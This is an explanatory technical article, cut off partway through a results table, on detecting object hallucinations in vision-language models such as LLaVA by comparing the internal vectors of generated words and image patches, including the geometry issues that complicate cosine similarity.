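# Detecting hallucinations by comparing word and image-patch embeddings in vision-language models

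## How a vision-language model reads an image and how it comes to describe absent objects

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image, converted into a sequence of vectors, as part of its input. Such models write captions and answer questions about pictures, but they sometimes describe things that are not there, which researchers call hallucination. *GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) gives an example in which a model's description of a birthday party photograph includes a dining table, although the picture contains no table.

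One can catch such errors by having a second model check the text, or by running the same model many times and seeing whether its answers agree, but both methods require extra computation. Another approach needs less because it uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing. It compares the internal vector for a generated word with the vectors for the patches of the image, and treats a low similarity as a sign that nothing in the picture supports the word. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that all methods of this kind may rely on the same signals that led to the error.

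### One image through LLaVA

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open model with a simple design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a small connector to join CLIP, an existing image encoder trained on pictures paired with text, to Vicuna, an existing conversational language model. Most detection papers test LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

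Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the software first crops or pads it to a square, depending on the implementation, and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the square into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and outputs one vector for each of the 576 patches. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so these vectors already carry some context, and the vector for a patch of fur can reflect the animal around it.

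CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model directly, so the connector converts them. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the converted sequence, whose vectors have as many entries as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. In its 7-billion-parameter version, each converted vector has 4,096 entries, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). The 576 vectors enter the language model ahead of the user's prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls them "visual words".

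The number 576 is specific to this design. InternVL3.5 takes a larger image, 448 by 448 pixels, and merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, which leaves 256 (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880 vectors, in five groups of 576, in the configuration tested in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). MiniGPT-4's connector uses learned queries to produce 32 vectors for the language model (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). In a model like that, a vector may not correspond to a single place in the image.

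### Layers, hidden states and the writing of a caption

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per input position. The vector for a position at a given layer is called that position's hidden state.

In each layer, attention lets each position collect information from other positions, in proportions that the layer computes for every input. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector, which requires vectors of equal length, so the length stays at 4,096 from the first layer to the last. Patches and words go through the same layers, so their hidden states also have the same length, and we can compare a word at any layer with a patch at any layer.

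Detection uses two kinds of hidden state. A patch embedding is the language model's hidden state at the position of one image patch. A contextual embedding is the hidden state of a generated word at an intermediate layer. With 576 patches and 32 layers, an image has 18,432 patch embeddings, and each generated word has 32 hidden states. That gives almost 590,000 possible pairings for a single word, so the designer of a detector must choose which ones to compare.

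In this kind of model, each position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. Because the image comes before the prompt, the patch embeddings don't depend on the user's question or the model's response.

The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It converts the last layer's hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Tests of detectors usually have the model pick the most probable token every time. After the model appends a word such as "sofa", its layers process the new position, and a similarity detector uses the hidden states they produce there. These states reflect the image, the prompt and the caption so far, including any mistakes in it.

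Word and patch vectors can be compared because they have the same length, but whether the comparison is meaningful depends on training. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they also trained the language model, using 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises. The objective in both stages is to give the words of the correct answer a high probability. Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings, but no term in the objective directly rewards a patch showing a cat for having a vector close to that of the word "cat", so any such closeness is a by-product of learning to predict text.

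### Absent objects and other errors

A hallucinated object is one that the generated text mentions but the image does not contain. Other errors concern objects that are in the image. If the caption mentions "a red car" and the car is blue, the attribute is wrong. If the cat is under the table and the caption puts it on top, the relation is wrong. If the caption describes one person on the left and another on the right, but the image shows only the one on the left, the count is wrong. Most detection work covers only absent objects because they are the easiest to label with existing annotations.

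In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues studied captioning systems that predate LLaVA and considered two main causes of naming absent objects. The system may misclassify what is in the image, or it may follow word patterns learned from text. To separate the two, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared the captioning systems' errors with each model's predictions. One system captioned a plate of food as having broccoli "and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first. Across variants of one captioning system, errors tended to resemble the text-only model's in those that hallucinated more and the image-only model's in those that hallucinated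 less.

Co-occurrence explains many of the mistakes. Rohrbach and colleagues found that "kitchen" often preceded a hallucinated sink and "sitting" a hallucinated dining table. The systems also tended to add a laptop when the picture contained a cat. Errors affected the words that followed them, which changed 47.3 per cent of the time when the researchers barred a system from naming absent objects. Hallucinated objects came late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence, and Chen and colleagues find that they also come late in the much longer captions of current models.

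Chen and colleagues test more directly whether a current model's error comes from language. They keep the caption, replace the picture with a uniform grey one, and check whether the model still predicts the absent object at the same point. If it does, the picture cannot have been the reason. Cases where the prediction changes are harder to interpret. They include errors of vision, but a grey square is also an unusual input and may disturb predictions for other reasons.

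LLaVA's training text may add to the problem. Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the 158,000 training examples using only captions and the coordinates of object boxes. Some details in that text are probably not visible in the photographs.

Some hallucinations start with the image. In an example from Park and Li, a model reports a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat looks like one. Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps for real and hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5 and found that different parts of the attention mechanism tended to focus on different objects when the word was hallucinated. They suggest that the model then blends features of several objects into one that is not there. Low image resolution may also contribute. Liu and colleagues report that higher resolution reduces hallucination, but the gain is slight on POPE,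 a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Raising the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 336 to 448 pixels improved its scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

### How researchers test a detector

The standard test of a hallucination detector uses captions written by the model. Park and Li drew 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes of object, and another 5,000 from Objects365, which has 365 classes and more labels per image. They had each model describe every image in detail, labelled each object it mentioned as real or hallucinated, and measured how well a detector's scores separated the two groups. LLaVA-1.5-7B produced 14,910 real and 4,121 hallucinated objects on MSCOCO, so about 22 per cent were hallucinated. The share was about 41 per cent on Objects365.

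The labels come from CHAIR, a procedure that Rohrbach and colleagues designed to measure how often captioning systems hallucinate. CHAIR converts each word of a caption to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR then checks whether the object is among those recorded for the image. For MSCOCO, these are the objects in the dataset's annotations plus those that people mentioned when they captioned the image. Using only one source makes CHAIR overcount hallucinations, because the annotations include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and captions leave out much of what people see.

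By convention, detection studies score the first token of an object's name when the name spans several. Park and Li and Chen and colleagues also score only the first mention of an object when the caption repeats it.

String matching ignores context, and Chen and colleagues list what goes wrong:

- Some models often used "orange" for the colour, and CHAIR took it for an absent fruit.
- A caption remarked that an empty park would be a great place for people to spend an afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as hallucinated.
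- If a caption quotes the words on a shirt and they include "cat", CHAIR looks for a cat.
- An invented second person goes unnoticed as long as the image contains one.

A detector that correctly rates the colour orange as well supported by the image is still scored as wrong under the label. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main analyses and found that putting it back did not change their conclusions. The result is also limited to MSCOCO's 80 classes, which do not include balloons, so a model that describes absent balloons gets the same result as one that does not.

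AUROC and AUPRC both measure how well a detector performs without requiring a choice of threshold. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random real object as better supported than a random hallucinated one. An AUROC of 80 per cent means that it orders four out of five such pairs correctly, and guessing gives 50 per cent. AUPRC, which some papers write AUPR, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Precision is the share of the objects the detector picks that belong to the class it is looking for, called the positive class, and recall is the share of that class that it finds. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all objects that are in the positive class. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, where the positive class is the hallucinated objects, that share is between 15 and 26 per cent across the six models. An AUPRC of 50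 per cent is therefore well above chance there, unlike an AUROC of 50 per cent.

Several other signals from the same run of the model can be used instead of similarity scores. One is output probability, usually expressed as a negative log-likelihood, where a word is suspect if the model gave it a low probability when choosing it. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at that point. Jiang and colleagues found that hallucinated words draw less on the image than real ones, and then introduced the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), which adds up the attention from a word to all the image patches over a range of middle layers (5 to 18 in LLaVA-1.5). The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) adds up the attention from the word to the earlier words of the caption, and a high score suggests that the word is hallucinated.

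## What cosine similarity between a word and an image patch measures

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching entries of the word and patch embeddings, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. It ranges from -1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for the same direction.

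Suppose that hidden states had three entries instead of 4,096, and that the word "cat" had the state (2, 1, 2), a patch of fur (1, 2, 2) and a patch of wall (-1, -2, 2). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9. The dot product of the word and the fur is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 3 × 3 = 9, gives a similarity of 0.89. The dot product of the word and the wall is -2 - 2 + 4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Doubling the fur patch to (2, 4, 4) doubles both the dot product and the product of the lengths, so the similarity stays at 0.89.

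The method assumes that the hidden states of a word and a patch point in similar directions if the patch shows the thing the word names. A detector would count the 0.89 as evidence for "cat", and would flag the word as a possible hallucination if every patch scored as low as the wall.

### What has to be true for this to work

For cosine similarity to indicate whether a patch shows a cat, the model must represent a cat by roughly the same direction in the hidden states of words and image patches. LLaVA's training objective doesn't require this. That direction must also make up a large enough part of both states to affect the cosine, which depends on every entry, including those that reflect grammar or the model's prediction of the next word. Finally, patches that show no cat must mostly lack the direction, which isn't guaranteed either because patches exchange information in both the encoder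 and the language model.

The premise seems to hold for only some patches. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) uses t-SNE to map patch and text vectors together, and finds that patches it calls "alive" cluster around the text, while "dead" patches form isolated groups. Removing random alive patches noticeably hurt the model's performance, but removing the same number of dead ones did not. Because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts angles, the map is only indirect evidence about cosine similarity.

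The premise also appears to fit some models better than others. Chen and colleagues tested ContextualLens, which takes the highest cosine similarity between a word's contextual embedding and any patch embedding. Its AUROC ranged from 86.7 per cent on InstructBLIP to 53.9 per cent on Gemma-4-E4B, which is close to chance. The premise may fail in Gemma, but a poor choice of layers or the reliance on a single best patch could also explain the low score.

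Du, Zhan and Yang (2026), in *ROT*, measured these similarities in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each word in the model's responses to 3,000 test cases, they averaged the hidden states of the image patches, weighted by the word's attention to each, and did the same for the preceding text. Hallucinated words were less similar than real ones to the image average, as the premise predicts, but also to the text average. Low similarity to the image is therefore not specific to missing visual support, and may partly reflect a hidden state that is unusual in general.

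Du and colleagues conclude that reliance on language alone cannot explain these hallucinations. They may be right, but the cosines are weak evidence for this, because a model can infer "sink" from "kitchen" without the hidden state for "sink" resembling an average of the preceding text.

### Anisotropy

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Centering before Pruning* (Wen, Lee and Choi, 2026) gives a typical angle of 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees, so even a cosine of 0.1 would be very unusual. The vectors inside language models, however, tend to share a direction, a property called anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measures it as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens.

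The vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a dot product of 99, and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. They differ only in their second entry, and the large first entry they share keeps the cosine close to 1. Centring the vectors means subtracting their mean, (10, 0), from each. This leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1.

Wen and colleagues found a milder version of this in the patch vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO. The mean cosine between two patches of the same image was 0.37. Only 2.3 per cent of pairs had a negative cosine, and none fell below -0.5. After the researchers subtracted each image's mean vector, 32 per cent of pairs fell below -0.5.

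For a word and a patch, a little algebra shows what the shared parts do. Write the word's state as $m + a$, where $m$ is the average over words and $a$ is what distinguishes this one. Write the patch's state as $n + b$ in the same way. The top of the cosine fraction is then

$$(m + a)\cdot(n + b) = m\cdot n + a\cdot n + m\cdot b + a\cdot b$$

Only the last term concerns the match between this word and this patch. The first is the same for every pair, so it shifts all the scores while barely changing their order, and AUROC depends only on order. The second term is a bigger problem because it raises or lowers a word's similarity to all patches at once. A word whose state aligns with the average patch will score high even on images that do not contain the object.

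Centring removes the first three terms, but it can also make a nearly average patch look like a strong match. In the two-dimensional example, a patch at (10, 0.01) is practically the average patch, but centring moves it to (0, 0.01), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with (0, 1) because cosine doesn't depend on length. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they used similarity to choose a small, varied set of patches to keep, which makes a model faster. When they kept 32 patches, choosing them by centred similarity gave worse results on most benchmarks than using the raw vectors. They attribute this to the loss of the original lengths, which had favoured distinctive patches. Their task was not hallucination detection, so centring might still help there.

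### Rogue dimensions

The shared part of a set of hidden states can sit in very few entries. Since the cosine is a sum, one can calculate what each dimension adds to it:

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In the example of (10, 1) and (10, -1), the first dimension contributes 0.99 and the second -0.01.

Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these contributions for four text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the later layers, between one and five of the 768 dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, dominated the similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity.

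A dimension with a large but constant value would do little harm, since it would raise all similarities together. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimension that contributed most to the cosine and compared the new similarities with the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, the new values explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the old, so that one dimension had largely determined which pairs looked alike. When they set dimensions to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most changed the models' predictions.

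One remedy is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. Without the division, a dimension with a very wide spread would still dominate the cosine similarity. After standardization, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of which words are alike.

LLaVA-1.5-7B also has extreme dimensions. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied patches that attract a lot of attention whatever word the model is processing. These patches have huge values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as does the token that marks the start of the text. Kang and colleagues count a patch as a "sink" when the larger of these two values is at least 20 times the root mean square of the entries in the patch's vector. The vector has 4,096 entries, so a single entry at 20 times the root mean square accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10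 per cent, of the vector's squared length. An entry at 40 times would account for 39 per cent.

Two sinks can therefore resemble each other regardless of what they show. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that sink tokens in a speech model had very high cosines with one another and with the start token. In LLaVA, the sinks carry little image content, and Kang and colleagues could remove them without much effect on the answers. How much sinks affect a detector depends on the word. An object word without extreme values in the same dimensions should have a low cosine with a sink, so a score that uses only the best-matching patches would mostly skip the sinks, while an average over all patches would include them.

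### The gap between image and text vectors

Word and patch embeddings also form separate groups, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) compares cosines at successive layers of language models that receive images. Cosines are much lower between image and text tokens than within either kind, and each kind occupies its own narrow cone of directions. As a result, a word can have a low cosine with a patch that shows what it names. A detector therefore depends on whether that cosine is higher than those of hallucinated words, more than on its absolute size.

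The gap is widest where the patches enter the language model. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that, for most incoming patches, the highest cosine with any word embedding in the vocabulary is only about 0.1. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small connector between an image encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only language model whose 743 billion parameters they left unchanged. After centring, an incoming patch's highest cosine with any word averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths.

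However, a simple linear classifier that read the connector's output could tell object patches from background with an AUROC of 96 per cent, so the patches did contain information about objects, in directions that the word embeddings do not use. A cosine near zero can therefore mean either that a patch lacks the object or that the model represents the object differently at that point.

Lee and colleagues then measured the gap at each layer. Using 18 MSCOCO photographs, they averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and those of the text tokens separately, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. The similarity was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, the last.

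This only partly supports the premise. The cosine between means describes the shared parts, $m$ and $n$, and when it rises, every word becomes more similar to every patch, whether or not they match. When Lee and colleagues plotted individual tokens, the image and text groups partly overlapped at the last layer but remained largely separable. A cosine of 0.5 between a word and a patch would be extraordinary at this model's input but might be ordinary at its last layer, so raw values from different layers can't be compared.

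The convergence also depends on how the model receives the image. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs trained on the same data. One places the patches in the input sequence, as LLaVA does. The other two feed visual features separately into each layer, so the patches never pass through the language model as tokens. In the first design, the image and text vectors began in separate cones and merged by the final layers, while in the other two they stayed apart at every depth. The comparison used a model with half a billion parameters and plots of the vectors reduced to three dimensions, which could miss some alignment, but it suggests that detecting hallucinations by similarity suits LLaVA's design better than the other two.

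Even models built on the same language model can differ in the anisotropy of their image tokens. Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, examined LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, which both use Mistral-7B but have different connectors. They measured anisotropy as the share of the variation among centred vectors that lies along a single direction. For image tokens, it rose and then fell across LLaVA-NeXT's layers but stayed low across OmniFusion's. They used only 16 examples, but those contained almost 22,000 image tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) likewise finds that typical best-match cosines between patches and text depend on which encoder is paired with which language model. A threshold such as 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning. Chen and colleagues rescale each detector's scores, using that detector's mean and standard deviation, before comparing how different detectors' scores respond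 to a change in the caption.

Subtracting separate means for words and patches would close much of the gap, but probably not all of it. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) studies models like CLIP, which encode images and text separately, and finds that the difference in means explains most of the mismatch between image and text embeddings. The rest comes from information that only one of the two types of embedding contains.

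### Where the gap may come from

One explanation for the gap is that patches have been processed more than words when they enter the language model. A patch has already been through an image encoder, while a word enters as a fixed vector from a table, the same in every sentence. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) argues that this imbalance contributes to the gap, based mainly on tests with PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model.

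They first looked at nearest neighbours at the input. The vectors closest to a patch showing a blueberry or a dog's eye belonged to visually related patches. The vectors closest to a word such as "ocean" were mostly variants of its spelling, followed by meaningless fragments. Patch vectors changed little from one layer to the next through the first ten layers, after which the cosine similarity between a patch's vectors in successive layers fell gradually to about 0.91, an angle of 24 degrees. A few such steps in the same direction would change a vector's direction substantially, so slow change from layer to layer is compatible with the convergence that Lee and colleagues measured.

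In another test, Shanbhag and colleagues copied hidden states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. Copying them at the text positions changed the model's output drastically, with an average divergence of 34.23, compared with 0.20 at the image positions. They take this as proof that patches hardly change as they pass through the model. But with so few layers left, little information can move from the patches to the text, so the output might barely change even if the patches had changed a great deal.

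Shanbhag and colleagues tested this explanation most directly by replacing some patch vectors at the input with the vectors of similar caption words. Attention to those positions increased, which they interpret as the model doing more processing on vectors that carry less meaning at the input. But they matched words to patches by cosine similarity at the input, where Lee and colleagues found that the best matches in GLM-5.2 were no better than chance. If the same is true of PaliGemma, the swap changed the content as well as the kind of vector. The test also used only 100 to 200 images, and Shanbhag and colleagues did not retrain a model to see whether richer word vectors would shrink the gap. Their explanation is plausible and fits with the gap being widest at the input, but these experiments do not establish it.

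### Cosine or Euclidean distance

Since cosine has these weaknesses, one might try another measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors, and it is closely related to cosine:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u, v)$$

If all vectors had length 1, the right-hand side would be $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, and the two measures would rank every pair identically. They can rank pairs differently only because hidden states differ in length.

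Park and Li tested their detector, GLSim, on MSCOCO with both measures. GLSim combines a word's similarity to its best-matching image patches with the word's similarity to the last token of the prompt. They also tested each part alone. Shikra is a vision-language model whose training emphasizes regions of the image.

| AUROC, per cent | LLaVA-1.5-7B, cosine | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Euclidean | Shikra, cosine | Shikra, Euclidean |
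|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 78.8 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Last prompt token only | 79.3 | 80.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Both combined | 83.7 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 81.3 |

In all three rows, Euclidean distance is slightly better on LLaVA and cosine similarity is slightly better on Shikra. The 0.3-point difference for the full score on LLaVA is no larger than the standard deviation Park and Li report across random seeds. Vector length seems to add little useful information, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model.

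Switching to Euclidean distance would not remove the geometric problems either. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their analysis with it and found that a few dimensions still dominated. The choice of layer changes the geometry far more than the choice of measure, as the rise from 0.02 to 0.91 in GLM-5.2 shows.

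## The word in its context compared with the word in the vocabulary

A detector can represent a word with either of two vectors from the model. Internal Confidence uses the word's row in the output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and turns the last hidden state into probabilities. This row is the same in every caption. ContextualLens instead uses the word's contextual embedding.

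### The logit lens and Internal Confidence

A model normally applies its output matrix only to the last layer's hidden state. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied it to earlier layers of a text-only model, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. This is the logit lens. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used it on image patches. (Nick Jiang, the first author, is not the Jiang who introduced the attention score SVAR.)

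Let $w_o$ be the output-matrix row for the object word $o$, and $h_l(i)$ the hidden state of patch $i$ at layer $l$. The logit lens gives the word this probability at that patch and layer:

$$p_l(o, i) = \frac{\exp(w_o \cdot h_l(i))}{\sum_{v} \exp(w_v \cdot h_l(i))}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Internal Confidence is the highest such probability anywhere in the image and at any layer:

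$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p_l(o, i)$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a word's score is the maximum of 18,432 probabilities. If a word consists of several tokens, Jiang and colleagues take the highest probability among those tokens. LLaVA's caption for a photograph of a man and a girl on a horse also mentions a dining table. "Horse" scores 96.3 per cent and "dining table" 2.4 per cent.

Internal Confidence is closely related to cosine similarity, since its formula contains the dot product of a word vector and a patch vector. But it also depends on the patch vector's length, because doubling the vector doubles every dot product and pushes the leading word's probability towards 1. A word's score also depends on how well other words fit the patch. If "person", "skier" and "girl" fit equally well and no other word fits at all, each gets a probability of one third, whereas a word's cosine with the patch is the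 same whatever other words fit. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is why the logit lens did poorly at identifying patches that show people but better with "toothbrush" and "broccoli", which have few alternative words.

Jiang and colleagues tested Internal Confidence as a detector on captions of 5,000 MSCOCO images. Its AUROC was 83 per cent on InstructBLIP and 68 per cent on LLaVA, compared with 55 and 47 for the model's output probability. This baseline looks unusually weak, since Park and Li measured 63.7 per cent for output probability on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Chen and colleagues measured 72.4. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues used the highest output probability among a word's tokens, and once a model has written the first piece of a word, the next piece is often nearly certain. In the two later studies, Internal Confidence beat output probability on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 9 and 6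 points, compared with 21 in Jiang and colleagues' test.

The patch probabilities also show where an object is. Jiang and colleagues took each patch's highest probability over all layers, enlarged the 24 by 24 grid to the size of the image and applied a threshold to separate object from background. On a segmentation test built from ImageNet photographs, these regions overlapped the true ones by 54 per cent on average (intersection divided by union), compared with 39 per cent for regions derived from LLaVA's attention.

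In another experiment, they edited the patches to remove an object. Given a vector $t$ for the object's name, they changed each patch state $h$ that had a positive dot product with it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the cosine between the new state and $t$ is zero. On LLaVA they used $\alpha = 3.5$, which makes the cosine negative. To get $t$, they had the language model read the object's name and took the hidden state of the name's last token, instead of using the output matrix. The edit therefore directly changes the similarity between a word's hidden state and the patches.

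When Jiang and colleagues edited out objects one at a time and had LLaVA write a new caption, 86 per cent of hallucinated objects disappeared, but only 7 per cent of real ones did. This fits the idea that patches support hallucinated objects only weakly. But any disturbance may make a model drop its least certain words first, which would also explain the difference. On 500 images, they also edited out every object whose Internal Confidence was below 10 per cent, and the hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions fell from 583 to 444.

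### The problem with a fixed word vector

The output matrix is trained to predict the next token from the last layer, so it may give the wrong words for a patch at an earlier layer. *LatentLens* compares the logit lens, which uses this matrix, with a search over words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the hidden states of the words. For each patch, they found the closest stored words by cosine similarity and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five described the patch or something related to it. Averaged over 15 models and the layers studied, this method gave a fitting description for 68 per cent of patches, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens.

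One image contained the printed word "couch". The nearest stored word was "couch", but the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch". A detector that used the logit lens could therefore give a low score to a word that is plainly in the image.

The gap matters less for Internal Confidence than those averages suggest. Internal Confidence takes its maximum over every layer, including the late layers where the logit lens gave fitting descriptions for 60 to 80 per cent of patches in some models. Hidden states also have a weakness. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added that in three models, a few stored words had been the nearest neighbour of most patches, whatever the image. Standardizing each dimension, separately for words and patches, removed the problem.

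### ContextualLens

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, replaced the row of the output matrix with the hidden states of the model's own answer. If the answer has $k$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, ContextualLens first averages their states at one layer, $l_T$:

$$h_{\text{ans}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{l_T}(t_i)$$

It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and every patch $p_j$ at a layer $l_I$, which may be a different one, and keeps the highest:

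$$\text{score} = \max_j\; \cos\big(h_{\text{ans}},\, h_{l_I}(p_j)\big)$$

Averaging gives a phrase such as "Melrose Ave." a single vector, whereas Internal Confidence can only score each piece of the phrase and take the highest score. A piece that is common to many words may score high even if the image doesn't support the whole phrase.

### The green jacket

Phukan and colleagues motivate the method with a picture of a person in a green jacket. The model answers a question about the person's hair with "green", which is wrong. The logit lens finds a high probability for "green" on the jacket and accepts the answer. ContextualLens gives it a low score. The argument for why it should do so has four premises:

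1. The hidden state of "green" in this answer represents green hair, and not only the colour.
2. The patches on the jacket represent a green jacket, and those on the head represent hair of another colour.
3. A patch that shares only the colour or only the hair with the answer has a clearly lower cosine than a patch that shares both.
4. No patch in the image combines the two.

If all four hold, the highest similarity is low and the detector catches the error.

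To see how this could work, let green, brown, hair and jacket be four perpendicular directions of length 1. The wrong answer, "green", has the state green + hair, the jacket patches are green + jacket, and the hair patches are brown + hair. The answer's cosine with either kind of patch is 1/2. If the model had correctly answered "brown", the state would be brown + hair, and its cosine with the hair patches would be 1. Vocabulary vectors can't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one, because "green" has a cosine of 0.71 with the jacket patches and "brown" has the same cosine with the hair patches.

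But taking the maximum over patches doesn't guarantee the result, because one misleading patch is enough to raise the score. A patch may mix features of the hair and the jacket, either because patches exchange information or because hair falls over a collar. If it contains green, jacket, brown and hair in equal parts, its cosine with the wrong answer, green + hair, is 0.71. The balance between colour and object matters even more. Suppose that colour dominates the wrong answer's state, making it 3 green + hair, and that the jacket is vivid, so its patches are 3 green + jacket. Their cosine is 9/10. If the hair patches carry little colour, say brown + 3 hair, their cosine with the correct answer, 3 brown + hair, is only 6/10, so the detector would score the wrong answer higher. Averaging over several of the best patches would not help here, since the jacket covers many patches.

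There is some evidence for the first two premises. Phukan and colleagues asked about the colour of a doll in one example and of a pillow in another. The answer was "brown" both times, but the best-matching patches depended on the object in the question. In another pair of examples, they asked what an older and a younger boy were holding. The answer was "ball" both times, but only the question about the younger boy also produced matches on his hand. These are selected examples, and they show where the matches are, not how high the scores are. For the patches, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example in which those on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward, so a patch can carry both an object's identity and its attributes.

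The argument also depends on the two objects being of different kinds. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models on groups of similar objects, where a model may wrongly give the colour of a neighbouring object. If a model says the left jacket is green when only the right one is, the image still contains a patch that shows a green jacket. ContextualLens could catch this error only if both the answer's state and the patches also represented position.

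### The test on HQH

Phukan and colleagues tested ContextualLens on HQH, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Measurers* (2024). HQH has 4,000 open-ended questions about photographs, 500 in each of eight categories. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from existing image annotations, and people then removed the bad ones. A language model also judges whether an answer matches the reference.

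Phukan and colleagues left out the category about which objects exist in the image, so they didn't test the kind of error most detection work studies. In each of the other seven categories, they used 250 questions to choose the two layers and the remaining 250 for the test. They compared ContextualLens with the logit lens and with the highest output probability among the answer's tokens. They ran the comparison on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternLM-XComposer2, which each have 7 billion parameters.

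The measure is average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve much as AUPRC does. The positive class appears to be the right answers, because the chance level is close to the model's accuracy. For the four categories about whole scenes (comparison, environment, relation and reading text), the chance level on Qwen2-VL-7B averages 0.62, and *Measuring the Measurers* reports that the model answered 64 per cent of such questions correctly.

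| Qwen2-VL-7B, average precision | Chance | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
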